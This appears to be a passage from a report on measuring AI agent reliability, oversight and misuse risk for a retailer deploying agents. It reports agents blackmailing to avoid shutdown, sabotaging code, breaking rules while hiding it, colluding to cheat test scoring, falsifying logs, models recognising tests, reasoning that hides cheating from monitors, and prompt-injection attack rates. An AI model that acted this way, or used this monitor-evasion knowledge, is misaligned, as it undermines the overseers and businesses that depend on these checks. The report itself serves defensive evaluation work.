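An agent can be more capable without being much more dependable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks five times each. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

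One of their twelve metrics shows what average accuracy hides. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

Suppose two agents both succeed in 80 percent of attempts. One always solves the same 80 percent of tasks and fails the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other solves each task in four out of five attempts, so its consistency is 0.36. The retailer could keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but could not predict when the second would fail.

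Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and very small gains on the general ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many still made mistakes when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

The retailer's payment agent chooses which payments the clerk sees, so the most relevant metric for it is how well an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. Recent models generally did better on this metric than earlier ones on the customer-service tasks, but not on the general tasks, where some of the newest did worse.

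Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent would still average well. Their separate safety score is

1 − (chance of breaking a rule × average severity)

with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that breaks a serious rule in 1 percent of tasks therefore gets 0.99, and so does an agent that breaks a minor rule in 4 percent. The first might delete databases while the second makes $40 mistakes, so a board should ask for frequency and severity separately, as the researchers also report them.

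The newest models broke fewer rules. Their most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is also the retailer's most frequent loss. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves beyond its pilot, with stricter levels for agents that work alone. Their study used only two benchmarks, relied on a language model to judge violations and did not include attackers.

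Reliability is only loosely related to control, since an agent could consistently exceed its authority. Consistency mainly makes other tests more informative, because one run in which the agent stays within its authority is then better evidence that it will do so in the next.

### Tests of a tendency to overstep

Researchers can test more directly for loss of control by staging a situation in which an agent could gain by deceiving someone or exceeding its authority. In earlier experiments of this kind, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes newer cases in which models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. A company can learn from such case studies which failures are possible and worth testing for, but not how often an ordinary invoice agent would do such things.

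In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This looks encouraging, but the decline could also come from models getting better at recognizing tests.

A model that gets better at recognizing tests can appear safer without behaving any differently in real tasks. Suppose a model oversteps in 1 percent of real tasks and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, the measured rate is 0.2 percent. If the next version recognizes 95 percent and still oversteps in 1 percent of real tasks, the measured rate falls to 0.05 percent, and the supplier could report a fourfold improvement. Developers know about this problem, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate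 underperformance.

A company can make its tests harder for an agent to recognize by replaying real requests in a copy of its own systems, with one thing changed. The forum post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* suggests that a small change can be enough to reveal rule-breaking. In it, an agent from an official tutorial received an unexpected response from a tool. In its written reasoning, the agent noted the rule that applied and a way to comply with it. It then broke the rule, hid this from the user and reasoned about what evaluators could observe. One case cannot establish a rate, but the retailer could copy the method by having the company register return a garbled entry and checking whether the payment agent asks for help.

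### Safe agents in unsafe teams

A company that tests only a single agent before deploying a team of nine has not tested the system it deploys. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager agent and eight coding agents, all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

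The task required software that would catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but these goals conflicted. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to miss.

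With Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agents' software, or about 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. An operator therefore can't forecast how a team will behave from a good result for a single agent, or from a good result for a team on a different task.

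The cause was largely *diffusion of responsibility*, as each agent kept to its own part of the work. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled software, and when they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to others. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one agent the authority to fix any part of the system.

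Missing more cases also saved money, but the teams did not check the finished software, so it seems less likely that they chose this trade-off deliberately. Based on the study, a company could plant a fault that arises only when two agents' work is combined, and count how often any agent reports it.

### Attempts to act outside authority

The most direct indicator for deployed agents is the number of unauthorized actions they attempt per 10,000 actions. The system that enforces the agents' limits can log each attempt automatically when it blocks it. The count comes from real work rather than a staged test.

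Suppose the retailer's release system blocks 15 such attempts by its coding agents in a year, or 3 per 10,000 code changes. That is too few for the retailer to detect a change in the rate quickly. It should expect about four attempts a quarter, but about one quarter in twelve would have seven or more by chance. An engineer should therefore read all 15 cases. The refund agents make 2 million decisions a year, so the same rate would produce 50 attempts a month, and the retailer could detect a doubling within weeks.

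The individual cases matter more than the count because the count gives a serious attempt the same weight as an agent opening the wrong folder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three attempts that an automated check stopped inside the company. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website. Another tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of running software. A third needed read-only access to billing records and tried to get full administrative control.

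The indicator has a serious weakness because the software records an attempt only if a limit blocks it. If an engineer gives the coding agents permission to edit the automated tests, switching off a test no longer counts as an attempt to exceed their permissions, and the rate falls. The company should report both the rate and the number of permissions it added. It should also count repeated tries at the same action as one attempt, because one agent that keeps retrying could otherwise double the rate.

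A check can also block actions by mistake. At the software company Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions included an action that Anthropic's check blocked, which Anthropic calls evidence that the check is effective. An overcautious check could produce the same figure, so someone has to read a sample of the blocked actions to see whether they should have been allowed.

Serious actions that the user did not ask for suggest loss of control. Anthropic measured them by having a model rate sessions that a safety system had already flagged, based on how much harm an action could do and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Such actions appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions where people approved each step and in 2.4 percent of those with an automated check. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates for ordinary work.

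### Actions nobody reviews or can undo

An organization can gauge how much harm an agent could do before anyone intervened by measuring the share of its actions that no person reviews and the share that nobody can undo. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic had a model classify 998,481 actions that customers' agents took through its public service. About 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible.

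The 73 percent figure for human involvement is an upper bound, because the classifier sometimes reported involvement where there was none. However, customers may review some work later, where Anthropic cannot observe it. Anthropic also examined each action separately, so it could not detect harm that builds up over a sequence. Nor could it always distinguish real actions from tests. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to find and undo.

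Averages like these can hide where the risk is greatest. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. At the retailer, supplier payments are only about 1 percent of the agents' actions, but if they average $10,000, they total $200 million a year, compared with $80 million in refund decisions. The retailer should report the value of payments that are both unreviewed and hard to reverse, since a payment held for 24 hours so a clerk can review it poses less risk than one that is sent immediately.

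This indicator measures exposure, so a rise does not prove that the agents have become less safe. People may be supervising them differently. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, but users might also interrupt more often because they attempt harder work or because the agent is slow, which was the reason for 17 percent of interruptions.

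### Why approval rates mislead

Many companies rely on a person to approve an agent's important actions, and then report how many requests that person approved. The figure depends on four things at once:

approval rate = 1 − (share of bad requests × share of them caught) − (share of good requests × share of them wrongly rejected)

If 1 percent of requests are bad, four very different reviewers have almost the same approval rate:

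| Reviewer | Bad requests caught | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | None | 100% |
| Catches half of the bad requests | 50% | 99.5% |
| Rejects one request in 200 at random | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Catches every bad request | 100% | 99% |

A high approval rate could mean that the agent rarely asks for anything bad or that nobody is reading the requests. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Anthropic thinks most of these are probably for safe commands, but suspects that many users click without reading. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do object when considering a whole plan.

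Anthropic commissioned a test of how well people review single commands, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the testers, 13.6 percent (143) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. These results are strong evidence of automation bias.

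Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so having a person review the commands that the check allowed would have raised the share caught only to 89.6 percent. The testers' catch rate was 5 percent on those 116 commands, compared with 13.6 percent on all commands, so a company that multiplied the two miss rates would overestimate its protection.

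Anthropic sells the automated check and used the result to justify making it the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an engineer whose database was at risk. Both are reasons to doubt that the 13.6 percent figure applies elsewhere, but neither explains why the testers did worse as the session went on.

Even a conscientious reviewer faces other problems. Szpruch and colleagues point out that agents work faster than people can inspect them, that long tasks overload reviewers, and that reviewers usually see a summary instead of everything the agent did. If the retailer's approval screen doesn't show that the agent changed a supplier's bank details an hour ago, no clerk can catch the problem there.

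IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond, and auditing their oversight regularly. Short response times can reveal poor review, since a clerk who approves payments in two seconds is not reading them. A clerk who takes forty seconds may simply be distracted, so longer times do not confirm careful review.

A seeded test corrects the measure by estimating how often the clerk catches unauthorized account changes. Each month the retailer could show the clerk 40 planted payments to accounts that the agent appears to have changed without authority, including some late in the day. If the clerk rejects 30, the estimated catch rate is 75 percent, with a plausible range of about 60 to 86 percent.

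### Testing the monitor

Software that monitors the agents needs the same kind of test. Suppose engineers plant 60 unauthorized actions in a copy of the retailer's systems. If the monitor catches all 60, the rule of three supports a miss rate below about 5 percent. If it catches 57, the observed miss rate is 5 percent, but the true rate could be as high as about 12 percent.

Whether a 5 percent miss rate is good enough depends on how often the agents overstep in ways that only the monitor could catch. If that happens 15 times a year, the monitor would miss one about every 16 months. The retailer then has to estimate how much that one could cost.

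The planted faults should come from the company's written scenarios. In the retailer's loss-of-control scenario, the monitoring system reacts when a test fails but not when an agent switches a test off. Planting a hundred test failures would not reveal this gap, but an engineer would find it in a few minutes by switching off a test.

The people who tune the monitor should not see all of the planted faults. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated check and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tried a second set of attacks that it had kept secret. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught.

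Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The secret set is the better evidence because Anthropic could not adjust the check to fit it. Anthropic warns that 7 percent is not the miss rate in real use, since Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses.

### When the written reasoning looks clean

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can search it for signs that an agent is planning to cheat. Google found a case in which the reasoning showed fewer of these signs while the behavior got worse. The training run penalized shortcuts in the model's written reasoning as well as in its actions.

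*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features that suggest cheating became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of cases in which the model cheated without mentioning it rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

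Suppose a model cheats in 1,000 cases, and its reasoning mentions the cheating in 888 of them. Cheating then rises by 26 percent, to 1,260 cases, but the reasoning mentions it in only about 801. A monitor that reads the reasoning would show a 10 percent fall in cheating, while the cases it missed would have risen from 112 to about 459.

This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any product. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer affected the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned its cheating stayed about the same throughout. Google takes this as evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the small run.

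A company that rents its model can create a similar pressure. If the retailer's engineers keep rewriting the agents' instructions until the monitor stops finding suspicious reasoning, they may only be selecting instructions that make the agents mention less. Reasoning that reveals misconduct is still worth acting on, but finding none is weak evidence of safety. The retailer should therefore compare the reasoning with what the agent did, and ask its supplier whether it trains models on their reasoning.

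### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored them so that they could cheat.

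The apparent isolation of OpenAI's many agents was falsely reassuring. Each had its own small task, but they divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A risk estimate that treated them as independent would have been far too low. A company that relies on isolation should regularly plant a harmless message with one agent and check whether it reaches another.

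In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had also falsified some entries. The falsifications were small and easy to notice, and METR did not see agents successfully alter the underlying records. The 7 percent comes from agents involved in the incident, so it is not a rate for agents in general. Still, counting violations from an agent's own log assumes the log is accurate. The retailer can check this by comparing the payment agent's log with the bank's statement each day and reporting the share of payments that match.

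The investigation also shows how hard it is to reconstruct such an incident. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

METR's findings suggest that a blocked task is an earlier warning sign. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that the designers had unintentionally made impossible. The Anthropic agent that tried to publish an internal report had just failed to upload it, and the tutorial agent broke its rule after an unexpected response. These are only a few cases, but in each the agent overstepped after something blocked its work. A company could therefore give its agents some impossible tasks in a test system and count how many they hand back to a person.

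### Time to stop and restore

A drill can measure the time to stop in the retailer's loss bound, as long as the clock starts at the first wrong action. Suppose a planted error goes unnoticed for 2 hours and 10 minutes, a manager takes 20 minutes to decide, and an engineer takes 5 minutes to cut off the agent's access. The time to stop is then 2 hours and 35 minutes. At 20 payments an hour of $50,000 each, the loss could reach about $2.6 million if there were no daily cap. Starting the clock at the alarm would give a time of only 25 minutes and a loss of about $400,000.

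The retailer should report its longest drill time as well as the average, and hold some drills at night and on weekends without warning. If it has run 12 drills under typical conditions, the chance that the next one takes longer than any of them is 1 in 13. A real incident may take longer still, because staff who realize they are in a drill know what to look for.

Stopping one agent may also not be enough. In the Hugging Face incident, the agent that set up the main communication channel passed its work to another agent with a larger budget. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI has said agents had been using such channels in training since May. A drill should therefore test whether staff can stop every agent that shares a model or a task, and whether they would notice a problem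 that began weeks earlier.

Recovery needs a separate drill. Engineers could delete a copy of the customer database using only the coding agents' permissions, then record how long recovery takes and how much data they get back. If those permissions also allow deleting the backups, the retailer finds out without losing real data. Nobody can reverse a data leak, so the retailer has to rely on limits that prevent one.

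### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What it tracks | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scores and task length | How long and difficult a task the agent could complete | How likely it is to overstep | Little, if somebody else publishes them |
| Reliability over repeated runs | Whether the agent behaves the same way each time | An agent that consistently exceeds its authority | Several runs of every task |
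| Tests of a tendency to overstep | Which kinds of overreach are possible | Behavior that changes when the model recognizes a test | Realistic scenarios and a copy of the company's systems |
| Attempts outside authority per 10,000 actions | Overreach in real work | Anything the permissions already allow | Enforced limits, and staff time to read each case |
| Share of actions unreviewed or irreversible | How much harm could happen before anyone intervenes | Whether the agent is getting worse, and whether reviewers pay attention | A classification of every type of action |
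| Human approval rate | How often reviewers say yes | Whether they would catch a bad request | Almost nothing |
| Share of seeded faults caught | How well a reviewer or monitor works | Kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant | Regular planting, and new faults after each model update |
| Signs of cheating in written reasoning | Plans that the model writes down | Cheating that it does not mention | Software to read the reasoning, and checks against the agent's actions |
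| Match between the agent's log and outside records | Whether the log is accurate | Actions that leave no outside record | A daily comparison |
| Time to stop and restore | How long damage can continue and how much is recoverable | Harm that nobody can reverse, such as a data leak | Staff time and short interruptions to service |

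## Indicators of misuse

How often an agent is misused depends on the agent and on how many people try to misuse it. A supplier can test how its model responds to an attack, but the retailer has to find out for itself how many criminals send it forged invoices and how much one of them could steal.

### Three kinds of misuse

Outsiders can plant instructions in material that an agent reads, as in the forged invoice that causes the payment agent to replace a supplier's bank details. Testers can measure how often an agent obeys planted instructions. That rate isn't enough to predict how many forged invoices the agent will pay, which the retailer needs to predict, because many forged invoices contain no instructions and are simply bills for money the retailer doesn't owe.

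Customers and staff can also direct an agent to do harm. An employee might have the payment agent pay a shell company, or a customer might talk a refund agent into an undeserved refund. Developers measure how often their models refuse malicious requests. That rate is useful to the retailer only if it predicts how often an agent helps with fraud that looks like ordinary work.

The newest problem is an outside agent that claims to act for a customer, such as a shopping assistant that asks for a refund to a different card. A retailer can count how many of these agents prove who sent them and what the customer allowed. That count is useful as an indicator only if it predicts how many transactions customers did not want.

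### What an attack success rate measures

An *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that get an agent to do what the attacker wants. It depends on who attacks, how many tries they get, which safeguards are running and what kind of work the agent does.

VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, failed all 200 times in a restricted coding setting. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the chance of success within 200 attempts was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. VentureBeat also reported that attacks on the later Opus 4.8, working in a web browser, succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them.

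A rate of 0.5 percent sounds low, but attackers can try again. As with an agent's steps between reviews, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts, each with chance *p*, is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Attempts at 0.5% each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 40 | 18% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

The retailer receives about 40 forgeries a year, so even this low rate would give criminals an 18 percent chance of at least one success. In practice attempts are not independent, and the formula usually predicts too many broken targets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each:

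| Test | Success per attempt | Predicted chance of at least one success | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 10 attempts | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, 100 attempts | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5 with safeguards, 200 attempts | 0.39% | 54% | 28% (11 of 40 scenarios) |

Attempts on the same target tend to have the same result. Suppose an attack works 1 percent of the time on half of an agent's tasks and never on the other half. The average success rate is 0.5 percent, but after 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen task, the chance of success is only about 50 percent because half of the tasks are immune.

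An attacker who finds a vulnerable task can keep going back to it. An attacker who learns from failures can also raise the success rate with each attempt, so the formula may predict too few successes.

When successful attacks cluster, the average stays the same, as it does when failures cluster among agents that share a model. The retailer could therefore estimate its expected loss without assuming that attacks succeed independently, as long as the success rate came from attackers like those it faces. To estimate the chance of losing more than $5 million, it would have to consider how the successes cluster.

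### The 2025 contest

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest public contest in attacking AI agents at the time. The security company Gray Swan ran it in March and April 2025, and the UK government's AI Security Institute sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models, without knowing which model they faced. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings with imitation tools and a set of rules. AI systems judged the attempts, and human experts handled appeals.

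About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4 percent. The organizers' headline rate was 12.7 percent because they divided successes by sessions instead of attempts. The denominator is therefore the first thing to check when comparing published rates.

Every model broke its rules at least once in every setting. Direct requests succeeded in 5.7 percent of sessions and planted instructions in 27.1 percent. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, such as an unauthorized purchase, at 4.2 percent for direct requests and 36.8 percent for planted instructions. An agent that reads outsiders' documents, like the retailer's payment agent, was therefore much more exposed than one that only talks to customers.

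Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, especially models from the same developer. So if the retailer had a second model check the payment agent's work, one forged invoice might get past both. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

The contestants were skilled, had a financial incentive and saw at once whether an attack had worked, so the rates don't show how often ordinary criminals would have succeeded. The models are also more than a year old.

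### What Anthropic reported in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 contains some much lower rates and some much higher ones. Gray Swan selected the 1,804 known attacks in the table from its contests. The adapting attacker is an automated system that Gray Swan trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used to score it. The stronger version had longer and more varied training. The extra safeguards inspect what the agent reads and, in the browser test, what it is about to do.

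| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, one attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Known attacks, within 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Adapting attacker | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.68%, 27 of 40 |
| Adapting attacker, extra safeguards | 2.05%, 18 of 40 | 0.39%, 11 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, extra safeguards | 12.80%, 36 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
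| Web browser, extra safeguards | 0%, 0 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

Fixed sets of known attacks understate what adaptive attackers can do, and Anthropic warns that these sets can give a false sense of security. Better training for the attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 with safeguards from 0.39 to 18.21 percent in the same scenarios. Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the weaker attacker but less safe against the stronger one.

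The zeros in the last row are also weaker evidence than they seem. By the rule of three, no successful attacks in 110 scenarios is consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7 percent of similar scenarios. The testers had also developed their attacks against an older model. When an earlier browser test of Opus 5 produced no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, The Decoder noted that OpenAI had said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

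A buyer may not be getting the model named in the report. When Fable 5.1's safeguards detect a possible request for help with hacking, they pass it to the older Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95 percent of the requests that received a valid response. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against people who ask for hacking help therefore made the agent easier to hijack with planted instructions. The retailer should ask its supplier which model will answer its agents' requests.

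Anthropic says it deliberately designed its coding tests to favor the attacker. A real criminal usually doesn't know how the retailer has set up its agent, and 200 attempts on one target might attract attention. The retailer therefore shouldn't use 18.21 percent in its loss model, but it shouldn't use 0.1 percent either.

Suppliers are difficult to compare because they report different things. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered one kind of connection, used attacks OpenAI already knew, and gave a score where higher is better.

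A more useful test for the retailer is to have the same skilled testers attack the old and new versions of its agent after each model update, in a copy of its invoice system. If they make 200 attempts against each version and succeed twice against the old one and ten times against the new one, the retailer should have a person review more payments until it knows why. This comparison can show that the agent has become easier to attack, but not how many attacks to expect.

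### Refusal rates

A *refusal rate* is the share of malicious requests that a model declines. A single rate for a model does not show how refusals differ between kinds of work. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious coding requests, such as requests for malware, and ran each one ten times. Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, refused 90.3 percent, and Opus 5 refused 83.6 percent. On 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, Opus 5 refused 93.75 percent and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71 percent.

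The rate at which a model refuses malicious requests is a poor guide to how well it resists prompt injection, where instructions are planted in the content it reads. Opus 4.8 refused malicious requests better than Opus 4.7, but Anthropic found it somewhat less robust to prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested, but did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test.

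A model's refusal rate can also rise because it refuses more legitimate requests. Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests far more reliably than its predecessor, but Anthropic reported that the model also refused more legitimate ones. A company that looks at refusals should ask for the refusal rates on both malicious and legitimate requests.

Even a perfect refusal rate would not protect the retailer from the employee with the shell company. The request, to pay a $49,000 invoice, is routine for the agent and does not look malicious. The information that would expose the fraud, such as who owns the shell company, is not in the request.

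A more relevant finding in Anthropic's report is that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it can't verify. The retailer could test for this by counting how often its payment agent acts on an approval that isn't in the company's records.

### Hacking scores

Hacking scores measure how well a model can break into computer systems. They help AI developers decide what to release, but a retailer can learn little from them about its own exposure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. A malicious user can therefore get different results from Fable and Mythos even though their underlying ability is the same.

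In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot tried to make its Kimi K3.1 Pro model less capable of hacking by removing cyberattack material from its training. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test, though it still scored far above its predecessor. The approach makes sense for a developer that publishes its models, because anyone who downloads one can remove the safeguards around it. But the payment agent needs no hacking skill to pay a forged invoice, so a lower score would not make the retailer's payments safer.

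A rise in AI models' hacking scores across the industry is still a reason to update the retailer's assumptions, because criminals use these models too and may launch more or better attacks. However, the scores don't measure how many criminals will target this retailer.

### What one agent's credentials can reach

A company can measure the potential damage without predicting anyone's behavior. It lists the money and data that somebody could reach with one agent's credentials, meaning the passwords and access keys it uses:

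| Agent | Money or data within reach |
|---|---|
| Payment agent | $1 million in any 24 hours if the bank enforces the cap, otherwise the whole account |
| Refund agents, one customer file per decision | About 5,500 customer records a day |
| Refund agents, open access to the database | 500,000 customer records at once |
| Coding agents | Customer data in the live systems, and any limit whose code they can edit |

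A list of official permissions is not enough because, as the last row shows, an agent that edits a payment limit can gain access to the bank account. An engineer should log in with each agent's credentials in a copy of the company's systems and try to access more than the list allows.

*Unused permissions* are a related measure. Nagaraj and Lee warned that attackers can exploit access that an agent never uses in ordinary work. Suppose the payment agent has 40 permissions and used 28 in the past quarter. The retailer can remove most of the other 12 with little disruption, after checking whether the agent needs any of them for rare jobs such as closing the year's accounts.

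The count of unused permissions treats them all alike, though one that exports every supplier's bank details matters more than ten that open old reports. The retailer should therefore report what the unused permissions can reach as well as how many there are. Managers could lower the count without reducing risk by merging an unused permission with one the agent uses daily, an example of Goodhart's law. The count also excludes the most dangerous permission, paying invoices, because the agent uses it every day.

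### Time to detect misuse, and fraud losses

The loss from repeated theft grows the longer it goes unnoticed. The employee with the shell company could take $2.5 million in a year, but only about $200,000 if somebody noticed after four weeks.

The auditors can measure this with a seeded test. Over a year, they could set up 12 harmless shell companies with bank accounts that the retailer controls, and have the agent pay them. Suppose staff question nine of them within 30 days, after ten days on average, and never notice the other three. The retailer should report that staff found nine of 12 within 30 days, because the ten-day average leaves out the three they missed. With so few tests, the true share could plausibly be between about 47 and 91 percent.

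The retailer has to record fraud losses because they are the outcome it wants to predict. But they arrive late, cover only the frauds that somebody discovers, and vary a lot by chance. The retailer expects to pay two forgeries a year. If the true average doubled to four, it would still record two or fewer in about a quarter of years, even if it discovered every forgery.

Measures of access and detection are more useful to the retailer than its model's refusal rate because they describe its own systems and staff. The retailer can act on them by removing a permission or checking new suppliers sooner. It can also calculate its maximum loss directly from the agent's access. A limit that the bank enforces stays the same when the model's supplier releases an update, although detection times may change.

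Neither measure shows how likely misuse is. Detection comes too late for a data leak, which may be over in seconds, and a planted shell company only tests for the kinds of fraud the auditors thought of. Limits on access do little against an employee who stays within the agent's normal work. The retailer still needs attack tests to find out how easily an outsider could use the access that remains.

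### Agents that act for customers

A company dealing with a customer's AI agent needs to know whom the agent represents and what that person allowed it to do. On 19 November 2026, the head of Singapore's financial regulator, Chia Der Jiun, announced a plan for a "know your agent" protocol. Goh's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026) reports that the protocol will give a financial institution information on the agent's identity, the customer it represents, its authority, its instructions, its origins and its reliability. The institution can then decide what the agent may do and give it a dedicated secure channel.

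Tan's *MAS to develop Know Your Agent protocol for finance* (2026) reports that many institutions have no terms or channels for AI agents yet, and that some customers give agents their login details, which Chia advised against. An agent that uses a customer's login can do whatever the customer can, and the bank cannot tell whether it is following instructions. Chia also asked who is responsible when an agent goes beyond its instructions, which an identity check does not settle. MAS will also set up a test environment where agents can manage a company's cash and make payments with digital money.

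McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) describes an effort by three payment companies to make their systems for agents work together. Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. Flanagan asks what identity checks mean for the people behind the agents. A company that collects more evidence about an agent may also learn more about its customer.

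The obvious indicator is the share of outside agents whose identity and authority the company has verified, but some agents never declare themselves. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) points out that an agent working in a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer. If 10,000 declared agents ask the retailer for refunds and it verifies 9,800 of them, the share is 98 percent. If another 30,000 undeclared agents arrive through customers' logins, the retailer has verified only 24.5 percent of all the agents.

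Verification also doesn't show that an agent is safe, because an attacker can hijack one that has genuine permission. Loosemore therefore also recommends protecting the transaction itself with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo it. These protections work even when the company doesn't know it is dealing with an agent.

The retailer can test its checks by having its own agents request refunds with permission that has expired or does not cover the refund. If it sends 300 such requests and rejects them all, it can claim to accept fewer than about 1 percent of similar requests. It should also track the total value of refunds that customers later dispute, including refunds whose requests appeared to come from humans.

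### Which measures to use

| Measure | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Supplier's attack success rate | Useful for choosing a model if the attacker, tries, safeguards and setting are known; not a forecast of losses |
| The retailer's own attack tests | Good for comparing model versions when the same testers attack both |
| Refusal rate | Weak for a deploying company, because most fraud looks like ordinary work; read it with the rate of wrongly refused requests |
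| Hacking score | Mainly for AI developers; a reason to review assumptions about attackers |
| Money and data one agent's credentials can reach | Strong for the size of a loss, provided an engineer tests the access; gives no likelihood |
| Unused permissions | Good for finding access to remove; misleading as a count alone |
| Time to detect planted misuse | Strong for repeated theft if it includes the cases nobody found; too late for data leaks |
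| Fraud losses | Necessary for checking the other measures; too late and too variable to give warning |
| Share of outside agents verified | Useful for declared agents only; needs limits on the action as well |

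## Reporting to the board and acting on a breach

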